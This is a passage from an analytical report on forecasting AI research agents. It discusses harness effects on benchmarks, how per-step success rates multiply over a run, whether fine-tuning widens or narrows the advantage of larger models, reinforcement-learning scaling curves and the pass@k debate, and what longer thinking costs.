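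This kind of prediction is limited for agents because their performance also depends on the harness. With the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best public harness using the same model reached 62%. A curve fitted only to properties of the model can't explain that difference. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best ones, and warned that both might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, their 95% interval for when agents match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

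Models from different companies can also perform differently as agents despite having the same general score. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared three models that each scored 75 on a general intelligence index. Working as single agents, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, at least a quarter higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro (0.36) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (0.34).

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) had more success with the less demanding question of how systems rank. Ranking six systems by their average public capability scores gave the same order as ranking them by their best results after 17 rounds of improvement on physical tasks. The chance of a random order matching is 1 in 720. But many measures of general strength might give the same order, and the order doesn't show how far apart the systems are. A single number may also be too little to describe a long run, since *Long-Horizon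 Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that starting performance and later growth are associated with different capabilities.

Ordinary benchmarks predict agent scores fairly well, to within several points for a typical model. That is often accurate enough for a single task, but a difference of a few points per step can decide whether a project with many steps usually succeeds or usually fails.

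### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a research run has ten steps, each of which has to succeed, and that success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then the product of the ten success rates:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{10}$$

| Success rate per step | All ten steps at this rate | Nine at this rate, one stuck at 50% |
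|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 19% |
| 95% | 60% | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the middle column, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95%, which would look like a small gain on a benchmark, takes the run from failing about two times in three to succeeding more often than not. The same arithmetic magnifies forecasting errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 4.6 percentage points. If the forecast for each step was 90% and the true rate is 94.6%, a ten-step run succeeds 57% of the time instead of the predicted 35%.

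The gains are smaller in the last column because one step stays at 50%, so the run can never succeed more than half the time, however good the other nine become. Improving those nine from 95% to 99% adds 14 points to the run's success rate, compared with 30 points when all ten steps improve from 95% to 99%. Improving the weak step helps more. Raising it from 50% to 60% makes the run a fifth more likely to succeed, while raising one of the others from 90% to 99% makes it only a tenth more likely.

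One can combine this with the scaling formula from Krajewski and colleagues. If every step follows the formula with the same constants, the logarithms add up, and the whole run obeys

$$-\ln P = \frac{10A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This is the same law with a constant ten times as large. With the α from the invented task above, a ten-step run needs about 2,100 times as much training compute as a single step to reach the same success rate. In the last row of that table, a single task succeeds 87% of the time, but ten in a row succeed only 24% of the time.

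If the steps have different exponents, the step with the smallest exponent improves most slowly and eventually contributes most of the sum. Further improvement in the run then depends mainly on that step, even if it began as one of the easier ones. This assumes that the formula applies to research steps. Krajewski and colleagues tested it on short benchmark tasks, and a literature review is unlikely to follow it exactly.

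### Repairs and shared errors

Real research agents depart from the multiplication model most obviously when they fix their own mistakes, as The AI Scientist does when a program crashes. Let d be the chance that the agent notices a failed step, and give it one more attempt with the same success rate p. The step's effective success rate is then

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With p at 90% and d at 80%, p′ is 97.2%, and ten steps succeed 75% of the time instead of 35%. If a better model raises p to 95% and d stays the same, ten steps succeed 89% of the time. Repair therefore makes long runs fail much less often than the simple product predicts, and a model that is also better at noticing errors would benefit from both improvements.

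But d varies widely with the kind of error. A crash is easy to notice because it prints an error message. A program that accidentally trains on its test data runs without an error and produces unusually good results, which an agent has little reason to question. For mistakes like that, d may be close to zero, and allowing extra attempts doesn't help because the agent doesn't know it needs to retry.

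The second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for a typing error but not if the model has misunderstood the dataset. A model that reviews its own code may likewise miss a mistake because it still has the misconception that caused it. Using different models to write and criticise code, as The AI Scientist does by default, should help somewhat, but models trained on much of the same text probably share some misconceptions.

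Correlated errors can also make a workflow succeed more often than the product of its step success rates implies. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds in 90 of 100 projects. If the failures all fall on the same ten difficult projects, the other 90 succeed. If each step fails on a different ten, no project succeeds. A 90% success rate per step can therefore give a project success rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, and the 35% in the table is one value in that range. At 95% per step the range is 50% to 95%, and at 99% it is 90% to 99%.

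A run can't succeed more often than its least reliable required step, counting any repairs to that step. This limit holds whatever the pattern of errors, unlike an estimate made by multiplying the steps' success rates. Raising the limit requires making that step more reliable, catching its failures better, or finding a way to do without it.

To find the weak step in a multi-step run, researchers would have to measure each step's success rate over several generations of models in the same workflow. A single score for a finished paper can't show which step is weak, because it combines the quality of the idea, the code, the analysis and the writing. One hint is that tuning was the weak step for GPT-5.6 Sol in the mathematics experiment by Lange and colleagues, but that is one model in one experiment, and a clearer instruction might fix it.

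The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that some weaknesses are slower to improve. On graduate-level science questions and reasoning about long stories, the best scores at a given amount of compute hardly changed from one period to the next, while mathematics scores rose. If checking an idea against the literature draws on the same abilities as the science and story questions, it may improve mainly when developers use more pretraining compute, without the extra gains that better methods brought to mathematics. However, the comparison covers open-weight models up to March 2025, and answering exam questions is only loosely related to judging whether an idea is new.

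The trend in *TasteVal* suggests that AI systems are improving quickly at choosing and interpreting experiments, even though no program can check a researcher's judgement the way it can check a sum. If its pace is steady, the efficiency with which AI systems use experimental compute doubles about every three months. Because this is a measure of efficiency rather than a success rate, it doesn't show how often an agent draws the right conclusion, but it is a reason to doubt that the steps that are hardest to check will also be the slowest to improve.

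## What fine-tuning does to the advantage of a larger model

The post-training that a model goes through before it reaches a research workflow can change how much a larger model's head start is worth. Take an invented test on which a 4-billion-parameter (4B) model scores 40% and a 30B model scores 55%. Fine-tuning both on the same material could do any of three things to the gap:

| | 4B | 30B | Gap |
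|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| After, if both rise evenly | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| After, if the curve steepens | 45% | 75% | 30 points |
| After, if the gap shrinks | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

Fine-tuning may raise the scores of a smaller and a larger model equally if it teaches both the same habit, such as checking a file before submitting it. It can widen the gap between their scores if the larger model has knowledge that it couldn't apply before fine-tuning. It can narrow the gap if it supplies something that only the smaller model lacked. In that case, pretraining a larger model improves a company's research system by less than the base models' scores suggest.

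### Scaling laws for transfer

An early attempt to describe this mathematically came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on a new kind of text, then worked out how much of that text a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. The difference is the effective data transferred, D_T. For small fine-tuning sets it follows a power law:

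$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are fitted constants. A larger model benefits more from pretraining. When Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, networks trained from scratch eventually stopped improving with size, while pretrained networks kept improving, though more slowly than they would have with more data.

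The formula also suggests that the larger model's advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.4 (invented values), and that pretraining helps a small model as much as nine more fine-tuning sets would, so its effective data is ten sets. A model ten times larger gets 2.5 times as much transfer (10^0.4), which brings its effective data to about 24 sets, or 2.4 times the small model's. If the fine-tuning set grows a hundredfold, transfer grows only 2.5-fold (100^0.2) for both models, and the larger model has only 1.3 times as much effective data as the small one. A set that large may be outside the range where the law holds, but the advantage shrinks whenever α is below 1, because transfer then grows more slowly than the fine-tuning set and pretraining contributes a smaller share of the effective data.

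Like the scaling law for pretraining, this one predicts loss rather than success at tasks. It also has no obvious successor that includes model size. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula based on the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, so it can estimate the value of longer pretraining but not of a larger model.

### An advantage that survives

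Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, added a stage between pretraining and post-training that they call agentic continual pretraining. They took base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and continued next-token prediction on about 300 billion tokens of mostly synthetic text about planning a search, choosing a tool and reasoning from the tool's output. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations and example agent runs. The resulting models, called AgentFounder, answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code.

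Average accuracy on these deep-research benchmarks was 20.4% at 1B parameters, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 20 points per tenfold increase over the first interval and 19 over the second. Larger models still have a large advantage after all the added training.

It isn't clear whether the training widened or narrowed that advantage, because Su and colleagues give no scores for the 1B and 4B models without the extra stage. The stage raised the 30B model's average over four benchmarks by about 6 points, and the 30B model leads the 4B model by 16 points. So even if the stage did nothing for the 4B model, the 30B model would probably have kept about 10 of those 16 points without it. This estimate is rough because the gain and the lead may not be averaged over the same benchmarks.

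The 30B model has more total parameters than the 4B model but uses fewer for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parameters, in this case about 3 billion of the 30 billion, while the 4B model uses all of its parameters every time. In the rule C ≈ 6ND, N is the number of parameters used per token, so pretraining the 30B model would take slightly less compute than pretraining the 4B model on the same text. Several other studies use the same pair of sizes, and their results show the value of more total parameters, which may differ from the value of more training compute.

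### Scientific Judge

Fine-tuning helped small models most in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicts which has more citations. This resembles the step of a workflow that decides which idea to pursue. The team used reinforcement learning to train eight existing models on up to 720,341 such pairs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and called the trained models Scientific Judge.

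They tested each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Someone guessing at random would score 25%. The gaps between the 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3 work out as follows:

| Test | 30B's lead before training | 30B's lead after | 30B's errors compared with 4B's, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 (in-domain) | 11.6 points | 5.4 points | 28% fewer | 24% fewer |
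| Citations, papers from 2025 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 20% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 11.5 | 9.1 | 33% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Online attention | 7.6 | 3.7 | 26% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Citations, biology preprints | 11.9 | 14.3 | 25% fewer | 33% fewer |

Only the top row is in-domain, meaning that its test pairs come from the same fields and years as the training pairs, but from different papers. With fine-tuning, the larger model's lead in points falls by more than half on that row and by more than two-thirds on the 2025 papers. It grows only in biology, where the change amounts to four of the 160 pairs.

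On the in-domain test, fine-tuning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3% and the 30B model's from 69.7% to 82.7%. Both had less room left to improve, so the gap in points had to shrink unless the larger model became much more accurate still. But the larger model made about a quarter fewer errors both before and after training, so its advantage hardly changed if each wrong choice in a workflow leads to a wasted experiment. Measured by errors, its advantage on review scores grew. The 2025 papers are the only test where the advantage clearly shrank by both measures. In that test's 194 pairs published after both models came out, the 30B model led by 1 point both before and after training. This may mean that the larger model did better on older papers partly because it remembered them, although with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

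Fine-tuning seems to shrink the larger model's lead most in the field the training data come from. Tong and colleagues trained separate versions on computer science papers alone. The 30B model's lead fell from 15.3 to 7.3 points in computer science, but only from 12.6 to 10.3 in physics, which these versions had not trained on. This fits the transfer law, in which a model relies more on its pretraining when it has little fine-tuning data for the task, though the law is about loss.

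The smallest models gained most of all, but their gains are hard to interpret:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 3B | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| 7B | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| 14B | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| 32B | 63.5% | 81.5% |

The untrained 1.5B model scored 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been doing something else. It would score zero on a pair if it always picked the paper it saw first, or if the scoring program couldn't read its answers. The same model scored 10.1% on GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, which suggests that its answers were unreadable. Tong and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Some of the 57-point gain therefore probably comes from the model learning how to answer, rather than from better scientific judgement. With the 1.5B and 3B models excluded, fine-tuning still narrows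 the gap between the 7B and 32B models from 13.3 points to 4.9.

Properties of the starting model other than its size also matter. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% and Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly the same size, scored 50.2%. After the same kind of training, they scored 57.9% and 76.6%. The gap grew from 4 points to 19, which no one could have predicted from the models' untrained scores on this test.

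The team also used the trained 4B judge as a reward for training models that propose research ideas. With three other language models as judges, the trained 30B model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and the trained 4B model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 76.5% of the time. Each model was compared only with its own untrained version, so these figures don't measure the gap between the 4B and 30B models, but they show no sign that the smaller model gained more.

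### Fine-tuning for machine-learning research

Most projects that fine-tune a model for machine-learning research train only one size. For instance, *AceGRPO* (2026) trains a 30B model, and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains a 4B model. Two projects compare sizes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen3 models at Meta by reinforcement learning. A difficulty with this is that every attempt has to train a machine-learning model, which took over three minutes on average for real competition tasks. The team had language models invent 848 small tasks with 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the time to about 14 seconds. They then tested the models on 22 real competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Converting their percentages into numbers of competitions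 gives:

| Out of 22 competitions | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submission, before training | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Valid submission, after | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| Better than the median human, before | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better than the median human, after | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Medal, before | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Medal, after | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Before fine-tuning, model size made almost no difference. Afterwards, the 30B model submitted a valid solution every time, while the 8B model still failed to do so in eight competitions, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For medals, the 30B model's lead grew from zero to one competition, which could easily be chance.

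The advantage of size also depended on the harness. On a separate set of 62 competitions, Zhou and colleagues scored the models by their rank against human competitors. In the MLE-Agent harness, the 30B model led the 14B model by 19.5 points before training and 26.0 after. In the AIDE harness, it trailed by 11.7 points before training and 9.1 after.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) fine-tuned 4B, 8B and 14B models on about 17,000 recorded runs of GPT-5 working on machine-learning tasks. On MLGym, a collection of such tasks, the gap between the 4B and 14B models barely changed, from 0.018 to 0.021 on a score of around 0.9. On MLAgentBench, another collection, it widened from 0.126 to 0.319. This widening is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs that varied a lot, and the increase in the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The 4B model also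 scored exactly zero in all three runs before fine-tuning, so the test couldn't measure how far behind it was.

These results don't show the narrowing that Tong and colleagues found, and they weakly suggest a steeper curve. The models' starting scores may be part of the reason. On an S-curve, the same improvement in ability widens a gap near the bottom and narrows it near the top. The 4B and 30B judges started at 58% and 70%, whereas the competition models won medals in only about one competition in six. If this is the explanation, the studies' results differ mostly because their tests differ in difficulty, and a larger base model should matter most for research tasks at which current systems usually fail.

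### What a new release changes

These comparisons can't be made from released models alone, because a new release usually changes the pretraining, post-training and tools together, and its score reflects only their combined effect.

Comparing models that had different training can be misleading about the effect of size, as the AgentFounder results show. Su and colleagues plotted two larger released models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, next to their own. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 43.0% and Kimi K2 scored 29.6%, which put both below the 30B AgentFounder and Kimi K2 below even the 4B one. But AgentFounder had extra training for this kind of task, so the comparison can't show what the larger models would have gained from the same training.

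Models of nearly the same size can also score very differently. Zhou and colleagues found that the 30B Qwen3 model, without further training, won medals in 13.6% of the 22 competitions. *MLExpert* (2026) reports 37.9% on the same competitions for a Qwen3.6 model, also without further training, that has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Size can't explain most of the difference. It could come from better pretraining data, better post-training or the harness, since *MLExpert* uses its own. Moving the same Qwen3.6 model into Claude Code raised the figure to 42.4%, so the harness does affect the score. The same uncertainty about causes applies to every point in a plot of scores against release date, like the one in the *Nature* article.

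Even the studies that compare sizes mostly start from models that have already been post-trained. Zhou and colleagues use "Base" for the off-the-shelf Qwen3 models, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and their 30B model is a later update than the other two. Tong and colleagues and Cai and colleagues also start from post-trained models. They measure how a second round of post-training changes the differences between sizes, which the first round had already altered. Of these teams, only Su and colleagues started from true base models.

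### A comparison that would separate the layers

To find the base model's contribution, researchers would have to vary the base model separately from the post-training. Let S(B, P) be the score of base model B after post-training recipe P, with the same harness, tasks and inference budget throughout. A smaller base model B₁, a larger one B₂, an old recipe P₁ and a new recipe P₂ give four combinations, but two successive releases supply only S(B₁, P₁) and S(B₂, P₂). If those scores are 30 and 50, the larger base model would account for 5 of the 20 points if B₁ would score 45 with the new recipe, or for 15 if B₁ would score 35.

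With all four scores, one can also calculate how the recipe changes the advantage of size:

$$I = [S(B_2,P_2)-S(B_1,P_2)]-[S(B_2,P_1)-S(B_1,P_1)]$$

I is zero if the new recipe raises both models evenly, positive if it steepens the curve, and negative if it narrows the gap.

Su and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, though with two base models of the same size. They took the 30B base model with and without agentic continual pretraining and fine-tuned each on three different sets of examples. These are the averages over four benchmarks:

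| Fine-tuning set | Ordinary base model | With the extra pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.8% | 42.6% | 5.8 points |
| B | 40.8% | 46.9% | 6.1 |
| C | 39.5% | 46.0% | 6.5 |

The better base model's average advantage was the same whichever set of examples the team used for fine-tuning, but its advantage on individual benchmarks varied. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the advantage was 4.5 points with set A and 14.3 with set C. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it was 6.9 points with set A and 1.0 with set C. How much of a base model's improvement remains after fine-tuning can therefore depend heavily on the examples, even if the average stays the same.

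Su and colleagues could add model sizes to this design with little extra work. They already have 1B and 4B models with the extra pretraining, so they would only need to fine-tune the 1B and 4B base models without it and test them on the same benchmarks. That would show whether the extra stage helps larger models more. To extend the result to research workflows, they would then run every model in the same harness. *Scientist World* (2026) shows how to isolate a single step. It trains an 8B model to propose ideas and has one fixed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out all of them, so differences in coding ability can't affect the comparison.

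Fine-tuning also needs to be repeated, because the gains can vary with the random seed. Cai and colleagues first found that their 8B model gained 9.1% on MLGym and their 14B model 5.9%, which suggested that fine-tuning narrows the gap between them. When they repeated the training with different seeds, the average gains were 4.4% for the 8B model and 4.0% for the 14B model.

Estimating I reliably would also take many more test runs. If medal rates are around 25%, results are independent, and each of the four combinations gets one attempt at each of 22 competitions, the standard error of I is about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 300 attempts per combination. *MLExpert* allows each attempt to use one H200 graphics processor for up to 12 hours, so under its limits the testing could take up to 14,400 processor-hours.

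## Reasoning training and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems provides two ways to get more out of a model after pretraining. Developers can use more compute for the reinforcement learning, and users can let the trained model write more tokens before it answers.

### How training lengthens a chain of thought

In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem. A checker gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each answer then gets an advantage:

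$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

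The reward doesn't depend on length. Chains of thought are usually thought to grow because, on hard problems, answers in which the model checks a result or abandons a failed approach are right more often than answers that go straight to a conclusion, so training favours the longer answers. Chains can grow until they make training unstable, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cut them off at about 12,000 tokens and made the model answer in most of their experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

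If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model's ability at the start of this training therefore determines which problems it can learn from.

Reasoning training began on a small scale. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from DeepSeek's share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total training compute by only about a third, while a tenfold increase in pretraining would raise it nearly tenfold.

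Longer thinking has less consistent effects. Agarwal and colleagues sorted each model's answers into short and long chains of thought. On easy problems, short chains were right more often in all eight models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with long chains and 22% with short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time with long chains and 61% with short ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning algorithm explains the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO, which has a known bias related to answer length, and Qwen3 was trained with another method. The comparison can't show whether length itself affected accuracy, since a chain may be long because the model got stuck.

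Commercial reasoning models often have an effort setting that lets the user choose roughly how long the model thinks. Scores tend to rise by a constant amount each time the number of tokens doubles, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens.

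### A scaling curve with a ceiling

The pretraining law predicts a loss that keeps falling towards the limit set by the text itself. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues predict the share of problems that the model solves, and they fit it with an S-curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R_C is the pass rate after C processor-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. To see how these work together, take invented values of R₀ = 25%, A = 65%, C_mid = 4,000 processor-hours and B = 1:

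| Processor-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 33.0% | |
| 4,000 | 50% | 45.0% | 12.0 points |
| 16,000 | 80% | 57.0% | 12.0 |
| 64,000 | 94% | 62.6% | 5.6 |
| 256,000 | 98% | 64.4% | 1.7 |

In their largest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 processor-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. The curve's ceiling was 64.5%, while a power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when they left out more of the early training. A forecast from the first half of the run would therefore have depended heavily on the choice of formula.

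The prediction extended to only twice the compute covered by the data it was based on. It also predicted scores only on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection, which were of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose with compute, but the team did not claim to predict them.

The performance ceiling in reinforcement learning depends partly on the base model. Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling than the 8B model and overtook its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The two models differ in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap.

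Other choices also changed the ceiling. Raising the output limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. With one early recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A company that fixes a numerical problem like this can therefore release a better reasoning model without changing its base model.

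No scaling law yet covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues fit each curve to one model and one set of training data, and they leave to future work a law that includes pretraining compute and model size. Until there is such a law, a company can predict the rest of a reinforcement learning run it has started, but not how much better the run would have gone with a larger base model.

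### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve, or only makes it solve the same problems more often. Most of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

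$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the single-attempt pass rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

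Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the base model's right answers to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. In the same competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the chains of thought of a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k they tried.

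*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a later reply by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, disputes the measure. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is 12.5%, so the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised the single-attempt score on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

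Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of the changes in both directions are probably chance, because a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chance explains less of the rise in pass@256 over a whole test, which suggests that the standard training recipe partly causes the decline.

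*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can let a model solve problems it usually failed before, just by making its existing skills more reliable, because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, one attempt succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and 256 attempts include at least one success about 22% of the time. If training raises each step to 80%, one attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, and 256 attempts almost always include a success.

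In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the training puzzles left out one arithmetic pattern and the longer patterns built on it. The trained model learned to use them anyway, starting with the shorter pattern. The base model could write such expressions but hardly ever wrote them for the right puzzle. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

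Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, best explain why these results differ. They pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems within that range. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. Standard mathematics tests resemble the problems within the pretraining range, because base models have already read much similar material.

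The base model still mattered in the successful cases. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also wrote the same kind of problem about different subject matter. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the new subject, even on the longest problems, when that subject made up 1% of pretraining, but failed when it made up 0.1% or less. These models had only 100 million parameters, so the 1% figure is unlikely to hold for a commercial model. But the need for some earlier exposure fits a proof cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), which shows that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already produces good answers often enough.

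If Yue's team is right, pretraining sets the limit, and a company must eventually improve its base model to make further progress. That limit may be a long way off. In their tests, the trained models still scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. If their critics are right, a company could go further with the same base model by training on harder problems as the model improves. The base model would then determine where this process can start and how much it costs, but it would not set the limit.

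For an AI-scientist workflow, the success rate on a single attempt usually matters more than the success rate over many attempts, because no program can pick out the one sound interpretation of an experiment the way it can pick the one correct proof out of 256. So even if reinforcement learning only made rare successes common, it could still greatly improve automated research. The dispute matters more for whether these systems will eventually do research of a kind that their base models could not have produced at all.

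### From checkable answers to research judgement

There is much less direct evidence from research work. The two Sakana AI studies can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the *Nature* plot, the reasoning models are also the newest, and in the later study, every model ran at high effort. In *TasteVal*, the heavier setup of Claude Opus 5.0 seemed to use experimental compute more efficiently, but the result was also consistent with no gain. That evidence suggests extra thinking helps a strong model choose experiments at most modestly.

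The gains from reasoning were smaller on science questions than on competition mathematics. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. The reasoning model scored 49 points higher on practice problems for a mathematics competition and 24 points higher on the science exam GPQA Diamond. The comparison is rough because starting scores differ between the tests. GPQA also has an answer key, unlike research tasks such as choosing a question.

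Training on research itself is difficult because checking is slow. In the study by Lange and colleagues, a single campaign on the world-model task could take 240 processor-hours of search. Sixteen attempts at that one task, enough for one group in GRPO, would take 3,840. The 100,000 processor-hours of Khatri's largest run would then pay for only about 26 groups, even before counting the cost of running the language model. (The two studies used different chips, so this is only a rough guide.)

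Developers get around the problem with quicker substitutes, such as the small artificial competitions of Zhou and colleagues. Tong and colleagues used citation comparisons to turn scientific taste into a question with checkable answers. Other language models preferred the ideas that came from this training, so reinforcement learning can probably improve at least part of research judgement. But a model trained to predict citations may learn what is fashionable, and a language model that judges ideas may have the same bias.

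The starting model also seems to affect how much this kind of training helps, since Qwen2.5 7B gained more than twice as many points from it as Llama 3.1 8B. This would fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do, but the gap could also come from differences in how easily the two models learn the answer format.

Steps that produce a quick and reliable score, such as debugging a program, should therefore gain the most from reasoning training. Choosing experiments could then become the step that limits the whole run. The rapid trend in *TasteVal* suggests this hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't show whether reasoning training, better pretraining or something else is responsible.

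### Paying for training and paying for use

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user. Thinking costs money each time. Ord argues that most of the gains from reasoning models have come from the second kind of spending. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different numbers of output tokens, read off what it would score with only as many tokens as the older model used, and called the difference from the older model the gain from training. He attributed the rest to longer thinking:

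| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice competition problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest chains had up to 30 times as many tokens, and so cost about 30 times as much. The Recursive Self-Improvement survey put the cost of The AI Scientist at about $15 per paper. If language model fees made up all of that, the same increase would raise the cost to about $450.

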